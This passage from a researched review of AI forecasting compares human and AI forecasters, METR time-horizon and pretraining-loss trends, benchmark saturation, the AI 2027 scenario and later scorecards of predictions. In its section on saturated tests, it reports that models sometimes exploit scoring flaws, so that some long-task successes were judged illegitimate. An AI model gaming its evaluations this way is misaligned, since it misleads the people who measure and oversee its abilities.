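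Good Judgment has also relied on evidence that is going out of date. In the spring, it cited the superforecasters' Brier score of 0.039 on market questions, against 0.059 for the best AI. By July, Cassi's system had passed the superforecasters on those questions. Good Judgment also cited Metaculus's statement that Metaculus's professForecasters had won every contest by a large margin. That was a fair description of the contests up to mid-2025, but not of the two in 2026. The superforecasters still do better in Good Judgment's own client work, though the company admits that the sample is small.

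A high p-value does not prove that two groups are equal, because a small test can miss a real difference. The figures for summer 2026 imply a 95% confidence interval of about −7 to +6 for the bot team's score. This means the probabilities the bots gave to the actual outcomes could have been, on average, anywhere from about 6% lower to 6% higher than the professionals' in relative terms. A gap of that size hardly matters to someone deciding how to get a forecast on an ordinary short-term question.

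The claim of parity seems right for the best systems on questions that resolve within a few months, but it is still unclear whether any of them has overtaken the best people. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, a forecaster who works with Preseen and has an interest in the bots' success nonetheless compares the recent tournaments to exhibition matches rather than strict tests. Human professionals now also use AI in their research, which is making the two sides harder to separate.

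### Answering large question sets cheaply

AI forecasts can be much cheaper and faster than forecasts from human superforecasters, which can cost more than $10,000 and take a week. Alexander asked an AI forecaster from the company FutureSearch whether the rate of colds in the US would halve by 2040. The forecast took five minutes, cost $8 and cited 212 sources for its answer of 7%. Preseen's system estimated 8.8%, and a human superforecaster estimated between 5% and 10%.

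At that price, the conditional-tree study could have kept all 75 of its questions. Measuring their value of information takes one forecast of extinction, 75 forecasts of the smaller events, and 75 forecasts of extinction, each assuming one of those events happens. That is 151 forecasts, or about $1,200. Researchers could repeat the forecasts every month to see which questions had become more informative.

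Half of those forecasts are conditional, and there is not yet evidence that AI systems are good at these. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, based on conversations with staff at the Forecasting Research Institute, says that about a year earlier the institute had found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. The staff expected gradual improvement and were working on a new test. They are also using Freeciv, a strategy computer game, to study causal forecasts. A researcher can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes, which is impossible with real elections or wars.

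Forecasters may also do poorly on AI progress itself. Alexander writes that leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. Good forecasters usually start from how often something has happened before and adjust a little, which works badly when the pace keeps changing. Telling an AI forecaster to assume fast progress does not fix this. According to the institute's staff, the forecaster then just raises its estimates on every AI question without working out what fast progress would mean for each.

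There is also very little evidence of how accurate forecasts are on long-term questions. Alexander asked two AI forecasters how likely the US and China were to agree a treaty to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch's system gave it a 1% chance and Preseen's gave it 2.2%. Alexander supports such a treaty and decided not to give up on it, reasoning that the question was unlike those on which the systems had proved accurate. He admitted that this looked bad, because he was rejecting their advice the first time it seriously challenged his views. There is no track record on such questions to show whether he was wrong to reject it.

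## Extrapolating trends

Trend extrapolation extends a pattern in something people have measured for years, such as test scores or computing power, whereas tournaments and markets collect people's opinions about the future. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call trend extrapolation the most widely used statistical forecasting technique, and their 2020 panel thought it highly feasible for AI.

### Fitting and extending a line

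A forecaster first chooses an indicator, meaning a quantity with past data that has some bearing on the target. Many indicators in computing grow by a roughly constant percentage each year. They curve upwards on an ordinary chart, but their logarithms form a straight line. The forecaster fits a line to the logarithms, extends it to a future date and converts back. For something that doubles every d months:

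H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

Here H₀ is the value today and H(t) is the value t months from now. The time needed to reach a target is:

months needed = d × log₂(target ÷ H₀)

The forecaster should also state how large the error could be. Some of the error comes from noise in the data, which lets several slopes fit the points about equally well. The forecasts from those slopes diverge more the further ahead they go. Standard statistics can estimate this part of the error. But the growth rate may also change, and a fit to past data contains very little information about that.

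In Russell and Norvig's 1995 forecast, the indicator was the Elo rating, which predicts chess results from the gap between two players:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

A chess player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76%, and one rated 400 points above should score about 91%. Every 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, so ratings are already logarithmic, and Russell and Norvig were right to draw a straight line through them. They had thirty years of data and needed to extend the line by only two years. People and programs were also rated on the same scale, so Kasparov's rating was the level the line had to reach.

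Gruetzemacher and colleagues call the chess forecast an exception among early attempts. It is therefore good evidence that extrapolation can work, but we can infer little from it about how often it does.

### How METR measures time horizons

The time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), is the nearest thing to a chess rating for today's AI systems. No single test was easy enough for GPT-2 and hard enough for the models of 2025. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR therefore combined three sets of tasks, ranging from chores of a few seconds to problems that can take an expert eight hours. METR put the tasks on one scale by measuring how long each takes a person.

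METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task. The AI system then gets six attempts at each task, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. One way to write the curve is:

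chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ H)^b)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and b is how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the chance of success is 50%, so H is the 50% time horizon. If H is two hours and b is 1, the system should complete 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

A two-hour horizon means that an AI system succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours. AI agents usually finish several times faster than people, so the horizon is not the time a system spends working alone. The chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

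In 2025 METR reported that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 it expanded its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and retested 14 models (METR, 2026). The change in tasks shortened the doubling time for models released since 2023 by about a fifth, from 165 days to 131. This was mainly because METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 57% and 35%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

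The latest figures come from a November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

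### From one hour to one working month

In early 2025 the best model METR had tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a time horizon of about one hour. A working month is about 167 hours, so the horizon would have to double about 7.4 times (log₂ 167) to reach a month. If it doubles every seven months, that would take about 52 months, until the middle of 2029. If it doubles every four months, it would take about 30 months, until the second half of 2027.

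METR's revised data support several values of d, depending on where the fit begins.

| Models included | Doubling time | Months from one hour to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 48 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 32 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 21 |

The 95% confidence interval for the doubling time in the middle row is 107 to 161 days, which gives a forecast of 26 to 39 months. The choice of starting year affects the forecast more than this uncertainty does, and it is a matter of judgment. A shorter period reflects recent conditions better but contains fewer models. METR found that exponential growth fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than linear or faster-than-exponential growth, but the falling doubling times in the table suggest that growth has sped up since.

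Errors in the starting level affect a forecast less than errors in the growth rate. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) notes that METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 13 times the bottom, but at one doubling every four months, the difference is only 15 months of progress.

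The forecasts from early 2025 can already be compared with what happened. Over 20 months, a one-hour horizon grows to about seven hours if it doubles every seven months, and to 32 hours if it doubles every four. The horizon reported for GPT-6 Astra is a working week, or about 40 hours. METR has since changed its tasks, so the comparison is inexact, but the long-run rate of one doubling every seven months was clearly too slow.

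### When the slope changes

In November 2026, OpenAI published a different indicator, the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. The loss measures how badly it predicts text that it has not seen:

loss = −average of ln(probability the model gave to the actual next token)

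On a sample of OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. The model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics had a loss of about 0.76. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the third model.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, fits a line with one bend to pretraining loss data. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a loss of around 0.70. Reaching that level from 0.76 would take 2.7 years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. Someone who extrapolated the trend in January 2026 would have had no reason to expect the shorter time.

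Whether the new slope will last depends on what caused it. *gw's Shortform* (2026), a forum post, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and released the delayed improvements almost at once. If so, the loss should fall more slowly again when the backlog runs out. OpenAI's own account is fairly similar. The company attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to AI doing the research, though it says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models.

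The bend may also be partly an artefact of measurement, a worry the philosopher Toby Ord has raised. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts this in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, but notes that the figures may not correct for a change, introduced with GPT-4o, in how OpenAI splits text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change could have hidden some earlier progress and made the old slope look too flat, but it could not have produced a bend in 2026 by itself.

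Another indicator can show a different trend. A capability index combines results from many tests of finished models, while the loss leaves out everything that happens after pretraining, including reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Anthropic's chief scientist makes this point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The table takes Kaplan's figures from a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026).

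| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss but very different abilities, and GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss but is not the most capable. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. By the estimates Lee gives, the time horizon of OpenAI's models grew roughly 90-fold over the same period, from four minutes to about six hours. A forecaster who relied on the loss would have missed most of that progress.

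Anthropic's index has sped up too. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast in 2026 as before, and that using AI in research could account for about 80% of the acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check this properly.

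A less dramatic possibility is that Anthropic got the same benefit from reinforcement learning that OpenAI had got a year earlier. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Nobody credited coding agents with that speedup, because they were not yet good enough. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* adds some indirect support. It reports an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models on Epoch AI's other metrics but not on WeirdML V2, which gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on.

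The slope could keep getting steeper if AI is speeding up its own development, but it should stay the same if a new training method gave each company a one-time boost. Both explanations fit a line with one bend, so forecasters can't yet tell from the data which is right.

### Saturated and contaminated tests

A test is saturated once scores approach the maximum, which Sarma and colleagues say often happens to leading benchmarks within two years of release. A score that has risen from 20% to 50% to 80% can't rise to 110%, so its growth has to slow even if the systems keep improving at the same rate. Replacing the test doesn't restore the trend, because scores on the new test aren't comparable with scores on the old one. Forecasters also can't extrapolate scores on the tests that will challenge the models of 2030, because those tests don't exist yet.

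Time horizons have no maximum in principle, but to measure them METR needs tasks that the best models fail. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones, which is why its confidence interval was wide. In May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Timing people on long tasks is expensive, and in the January version METR had human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest.

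According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate. Models sometimes exploit a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work, which inflates the newest and most important points on the chart.

Another problem is contamination, which occurs when test questions or answers get into a model's training data and raise its score without any gain in ability. Contamination may also distort the slope of a trend, because copies and discussions of a popular test build up online over the years and give later models more chances to learn the answers. Sarma and colleagues recommend tests with new questions every month and tests that generate their questions when they are run. METR keeps some of its tasks private and, when it tests open models, uses only computing providers that retain no data. Keeping tasks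 private protects the trend, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to judge the quality of the tasks.

### Better scores and useful work

Even a clean, unsaturated test may not measure anything people need. Second Thoughts gives the example of language models that had passed human scores on one reading comprehension benchmark by 2018 but were still useless for most tasks.

The best current evidence on this comes from inside the AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often AI agents completed real research tasks alone. From March to October 2026, success rose quickly, from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. But the task length at which agents succeed half the time is still below four hours on OpenAI's tasks, compared with about a working week on METR's. Success also varied by type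 of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam) puts the 80% horizon for such work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates on METR's scale are 33 and 41 times as long. Part of this gap comes from different definitions. METR times people new to a project, and Naam acknowledges that an expert who knows it well may be up to ten times faster, which would still leave a gap of at least threefold.

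Naam also thinks real-world progress is much slower than the charts imply, but that depends on which success rate is used. If a curve like METR's fits OpenAI's four percentages, the 50% horizon grew from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon grew only from about 13 minutes to 16. These estimates are rough because they extend the curve well beyond the two ranges of task length that OpenAI reported. They suggest that agents are getting much better at attempting long tasks but only slightly better at completing short ones reliably. On METR's own tasks, though, the trends at 50% and 80% are very similar.

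The difference may arise because METR's main tasks have clear instructions and results that a computer can check, which are also the conditions in which reinforcement learning works best. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, which takes judgement. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, though the newest models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year.

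AI capability can also be measured by cost. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people and AI achieve the same improvement. METR tested six models on a public contest to train a small language model faster, where human contributors spend roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, so people were still the better value at budgets above a few thousand dollars.

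### Why a trend needs a set of questions

A forecaster in late 2025 could have extended OpenAI's nearly flat loss or METR's steeply rising time horizons. Both trends were real, and the data can't show which one matters because that depends on what someone wants to know. A government worried about AI systems automating AI research should probably follow success on real research tasks, while an employer might care more about cost. An agenda helps because people have to argue about the choice before they see which trend supports their views.

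Extrapolation also can't show what will happen once an indicator reaches some value. The formula gives a date for a time horizon of 167 hours, but not how many programmers a company would then employ or how much faster its research would go. Forecasters can ask about these effects in conditional questions, using a point on the trend as the condition. Sarma and colleagues similarly propose that governments reconsider their plans once AI systems can complete multi-week software projects alone. Several influential scenarios of AI's future also rely on time horizons. The AI Futures Project, which produced one of them, called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs" (quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*).

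Forecasting questions also depend on measured trends. When AI Impacts asked researchers about human-level AI, the researchers had no agreed measurements to start from, and the wording moved the answer by more than 60 years. Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* asks about something people can calculate. Manifold users at one point gave a 70% chance to a doubling time below four and a half months. They still disagreed about the number, but METR's data will show who was closer. If METR changes its tasks, the question's rules accept a new version only if it is a clear successor of comparable difficulty. This precaution is sensible because the January revision moved METR's estimate from 5.4 months to 4.3.

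The argument over OpenAI's loss shows how a trend can lead to a good question. The loss should soon go back to falling slowly if gw is right about the backlog, but should keep falling quickly if AI is now driving the research. So a forecaster could ask whether the loss will fall by closer to 0.02 or 0.16 over 2027. Both rates come from the data, but someone had to notice that they could distinguish between the two explanations, and the question can be resolved only if OpenAI keeps publishing its figures.

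### Whether simple trends beat expert panels

The closest published comparison of simple trends with expert panels on AI comes from the 2022 tournament on existential risk, where even the median forecast did not beat a rule that extended the current trend. Some defenders of extrapolation would say that simple trends have beaten expert panels on AI, and that the discussion above therefore gives people too much credit. But most of the tournament's questions were about other subjects, so the result is weak evidence about AI in particular.

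Extrapolating the trend has predicted time horizons better than the Forecasting Research Institute's panel did. In 2025, the median expert expected that AI would not complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success until 2030. Naam's comparison implies that the best models have already reached nearly nine hours on METR's scale, although this figure was converted from a capability index, not measured directly.

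Extrapolating simple trends has also produced forecasts that were too low. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Ajeya Cotra describes forecasting the 50% horizon for the end of 2026. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but Cotra suspected that progress had sped up and estimated 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of about 40. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours, and the horizon of a working week reported in November is around that 80th percentile. Cotra's estimate was closer than the trend but still too low. A line through the early scores on the MATH benchmark would also hardly have reached the 2022 result that surprised Steinhardt's forecasters.

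The claim is therefore plausible for a few measures of software ability but unproven for AI in general. It is also easy to support unfairly, because anyone who already knows the result can find a trend line that would have predicted it. A fair test would fix the indicator, the starting year and the type of curve in advance. The Forecasting Research Institute already shows its panelists past data where they exist, so a researcher could extend each series using one fixed rule and score the results alongside the experts' forecasts.

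## Forecasts and scenarios by individuals

One person or a small team can give a single account in which chips, research and politics affect one another. They can revise it within days, and readers know who is responsible if it fails. A fixed rule for extending a trend gives a date without explaining why the trend should continue. A panel's answers don't explain it either. Each expert may have a theory, but the median on one question can come from a sceptic and the median on the next from an optimist, so perhaps nobody believes the whole set of medians.

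Such an account can be useful even when its date is wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that most of the assumptions in Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model have held up, including the central one that progress would come from computing power, but that its forecast of AGI around the 2050s was about twenty years too late. Because Cotra had written down each step, John Crox, who reviewed an updated version of the model in 2025, could compare its inputs with five years of data and look for the faulty ones, which is not possible with a survey median.

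### The story and its probability

The most discussed recent example is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had written a shorter story in 2021 about AI up to 2026. The team said *AI 2027* drew on "previous forecasting successes", as well as trends, war games and expert feedback.

The story follows a fictional company, OpenBrain. In mid-2025, AI agents impress people but few use them. OpenBrain then trains a model to speed up its own research, and coding becomes largely automated in early 2026. China's government responds by concentrating the country's AI projects and computing power. In March 2027 OpenBrain has a superhuman coder, and by the end of that year it has superintelligence. The reader then chooses between two endings.

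The team did not think the whole story was likely. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland gave perhaps a 10% or 20% chance that the AI would end up with the exact goals in the story. The story's dates were also earlier than the team's median forecasts. Scott Alexander, another member, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that 2027 was still Kokotajlo's most likely year, but that his median had moved to 2028 and other members' medians were later. Alexander suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

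Writers of scenarios can easily end up with early dates, because a story in which nothing is delayed can be plausible at every step and still be much faster than the writer expects. Suppose a story has four steps, and each has a 60% chance of taking three months and a 40% chance of taking a year. If the writer always chooses the most likely next step, the story takes 12 months. But the chance that all four steps go quickly is only 0.6⁴, or 13%, and the median total is 30 months.

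### The timelines model

A separate numerical forecast, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), accompanied the date given for the superhuman coder. It defined the milestone strictly. The company must be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, with each agent completing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

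Their first method extends METR's time horizons. It starts from the 15-minute tasks that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete with 80% success, and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland's median estimate was that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years on METR's scale, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years. Lifland gave a 45% chance that the doubling time would stay constant, a 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before, and a 10% chance that doublings would get slower. If they get faster, the time needed for N doublings is:

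months needed = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9^N) ÷ 0.1

Going from 15-minute tasks to tasks that take ten working years requires about 16.3 doublings. At a constant rate, this would take 73 months, until spring 2031. If each doubling takes less time than the last, it would take 37 months, until spring 2028. On this second assumption, any number of doublings would fit within 45 months, so AI systems would be able to do tasks of any length by the end of 2028. The full model then adjusts for cost, speed, unreleased models and the help that AI gives to AI research.

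The second method starts with RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated when AI would match the best humans on these tasks, then added time for everything the benchmark leaves out. Lifland's median estimates included three months for coping with large codebases, six for working without outside feedback, and five and a half for unforeseen gaps.

Three professional forecasters from FutureSearch also used the second method. Their median was 2032, compared with 2028 for Lifland and 2027 for Jurkovic. In *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, FutureSearch endorsed the method while defending its later date. The forecasts evidently depended mostly on the inputs to the method. When Lifland allowed for factors outside both methods, his median was 2030, three years later than in the story.

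### Criticisms of the model

The most detailed criticism came from titotal, a computational physicist, whose *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025) objected that almost no data supported the accelerating curve and that its shape was arbitrary. The forecasters had also set the date for RE-Bench by judgement despite fitting a curve to the scores, and a graph they shared online did not match the model's output.

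Lifland and Kokotajlo accepted several complaints, including the one about the graph, and paid titotal $500, but they rejected the main conclusion. They thought that nobody can forecast such a milestone from data alone, and that an imperfect published model is better than an unpublished hunch because others can criticize it. Lifland conceded that the number of freely chosen inputs was a reason to distrust the forecast. He thought that if growth were certain not to accelerate by itself, the chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027 would fall a lot but stay above 10%.

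titotal seems right that the model added little evidence to its authors' judgement. But a constant doubling time is an assumption as well, and recent data hardly help to choose between the two curves. Starting in March 2025, the accelerating curve reaches nine hours in October 2026 and the constant one in February 2027. The best models appear to have reached about nine hours this autumn. A gap of four months is too small to settle anything when METR's measurements are this uncertain, yet the same curves are three years apart on the ten-year horizon.

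Another critic, in *Comments on AI 2027*, objected to the second method, arguing that people usually discover new gaps once AI has closed the old ones. A reply agreed that this was a fair warning, since people once thought a machine that could play chess would be able to do everything else.

The code also mistakenly made AI's contribution to research grow too fast. Halfway to a superhuman coder, research might have been going 3.06 times as fast as without AI, instead of the intended 1.87. Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed the error in December 2025 and estimated that it had moved the median by about nine months. Few readers could have found an error like this in one expert's answer to a survey.

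### How the predictions turned out

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February 2026 that reality was moving at about 65% of the pace of the AI 2027 scenario. The table includes some of the predictions they graded then and others that have come due since.

| Prediction | In the story or its model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
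| Leading company's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months among US companies |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | about $65 billion |
| 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | about three working weeks | about nine hours by autumn |

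Most of the descriptive predictions for 2025 were largely accurate, including the one that personal-assistant agents would struggle to find users while coding agents changed their users' work. Lifland and Kokotajlo admit that some were easy because they were already true when the story came out.

To turn a pace into a date, the team stretches the story's calendar:

new date = April 2025 + (date in the story − April 2025) ÷ pace

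The story's final acceleration begins about 21 months after publication. At 65% of the story's pace, it would begin after 32 months, in late 2027. But the 65% depends on how the graders combined the results. They averaged within categories first, because seven of their 15 predictions were about computing power. The median of the individual predictions was 84%, which would move the start to about May 2027. A single multiplier also assumes that everything speeds up or slows down together, which the last two rows of the table clearly contradict.

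In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%. The early-2026 section on coding had been accurate, but there was no sign that China's government had merged its AI projects. The largest error was about public attention to AI, which had not increased in the survey the team chose to track. Part of the improvement may come from the team dropping the old benchmark predictions, including the miss on SWE-bench. Using only recent predictions may be reasonable, but authors who grade their own work should set such rules in advance.

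Outsiders have disagreed just as much. *Checking in on AI-2027* found reality only about a month behind the scenario in autumn 2025, while *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* suggested from two agent benchmarks that progress might be taking twice as long as predicted.

### Revising the forecast

The AI Futures Project team has often changed its forecasts, moving them both earlier and later. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the original model had. The team then moved its forecasts earlier three times in 2026. The table shows two authors' medians for an "Automated Coder", the point at which the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

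| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) gave new METR data as the main reason for the April change. But Kokotajlo had also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That adjustment may have been sensible, but it did not follow from any measurement.

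By August the team preferred a different indicator. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, used coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. If uplift minus one doubles every d months, the wait is:

months needed = d × log₂((uplift required − 1) ÷ (uplift today − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 today, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months, which give 21 months, or May 2028. The weakest of these estimates is today's uplift. A METR study had measured between 1.04 and 1.2, which is probably too low because enthusiasts avoided taking part, while Anthropic's staff put their own at about 4. Starting from 1.2 lengthens the forecast to 33 months, and starting from 4 shortens it to 13. The team found it encouraging that methods based on uplift, revenue and time horizons gave similar dates. This agreement is some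 evidence for the dates, but it is weaker because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods.

The August update also changed the question. The forecasters decided to predict what would happen if AI advanced as fast as is technically feasible, and acknowledged that some of them had already been assuming this while others had not. The earlier medians may therefore not be fully comparable with the later ones. If governments slow AI down, nobody will be able to score the new forecasts, because they assume no such slowdown.

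In the November update, all the authors came to expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, mostly because of METR's report on Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues calculated from the report that AI was already making overall progress 1.7 times as fast, five months earlier than in the story. Less than three months before, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given this less than a 4% chance. They acknowledged this, listed possible reasons for the mistake, and warned that they had written quickly and might have made others.

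Because the parts of their model are connected, they could also keep only the simulations that matched METR's figure and see what happened next, which a panel's median forecast does not allow. The median date in those simulations was February 2027, whereas their simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. But the filtered forecast relies on a small, unusual share of the simulations and on one estimate. METR itself would not have been surprised by a total acceleration anywhere between 1.3 and 3. If the true figure is near the bottom of that range, the authors will probably have to move their dates back again.

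### Todd's scoring of 18 months of forecasts

In October 2026 Todd compared this team's record with those of superforecasters, AI researchers, the public, company leaders and himself. Superforecasters and the public had the worst records. Todd had joined LEAP in August 2025, so he could compare his own formal answers with the panel's. He also checked an article he had written in March 2025 and used the AI Impacts survey of December 2024.

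Todd predicted a top FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026. That was more optimistic than most of the panel, but the best score had passed 32% by the end of 2025 and stood at 94% in September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion by July. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for the leading AI companies may have been too high. Most forecasters expected an 80% time horizon of about three hours by the end of 2026, but Todd's forecast of six hours looked about right.

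The forecasts about mathematics had the largest errors. The median researcher in the AI Impacts survey expected AI to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems in about 2054. Todd gave this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to have predicted such a result, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had called his forecast "pure fantasy".

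Company leaders, by contrast, were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that when they promised something in six months, expecting it in six to 18 months would have worked well. This advice is useful but sets a generous test, because a development can take three times as long as promised and still pass.

Todd's article compares forecast medians and ranges with results, but it uses no single scoring rule and has no set of questions that everyone answered. Todd could compare five of his own formal forecasts with results. Three results fell inside his range, and the other two forecasts were much too low. The evidence for the direction of the errors is convincing because the same direction appears in benchmarks, revenue and mathematics, but the exact ranking of the groups is less certain.

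The conclusion that almost everyone underestimated the pace of AI progress also depends on which questions forecasters answered. In a survey that asked everyone the same questions about 2025, Epoch AI found that the median benchmark forecasts were fairly accurate overall. Forecasters were 20 points too low on Cybench, a security test, but seven points too high on SWE-bench Verified. They underestimated revenue by about half and overestimated public attention to AI. Todd himself notes that he and most others correctly expected no large effects on employment or GDP by now.

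### What a good individual record proves

People remember forecasters for their hits. If 1,000 people each answered ten yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, about eleven would get at least nine right, and those eleven would attract the followers. Kokotajlo's 2021 story is better evidence of skill than such a record because he published it in advance and in detail, but readers would still need to know how many similar stories from 2021 they have forgotten. Lifland has a stronger claim to general skill because he is the all-time leader in RAND's forecasting competition, where everyone can also see the losers' results.

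Remembering only the failures is just as misleading. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) collects what it calls the loudest predictions about AI. By August it had graded five and marked four as misses, including predictions by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk. This looks much worse than Todd's verdict on company leaders, partly because a yes-or-no grade treats a prediction that comes true a month late the same as one that never comes true. One of the misses was Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. Whether he was badly wrong depends on whose code he meant, because the head of Anthropic's coding product said in January 2026 that AI was writing nearly all the company's code, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026).

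Loose wording causes trouble for independent forecasters too. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* grades the essays of Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher. It marks down a claim about AI secrets on a broad reading, but acknowledges that the claim is still true on a narrow one.

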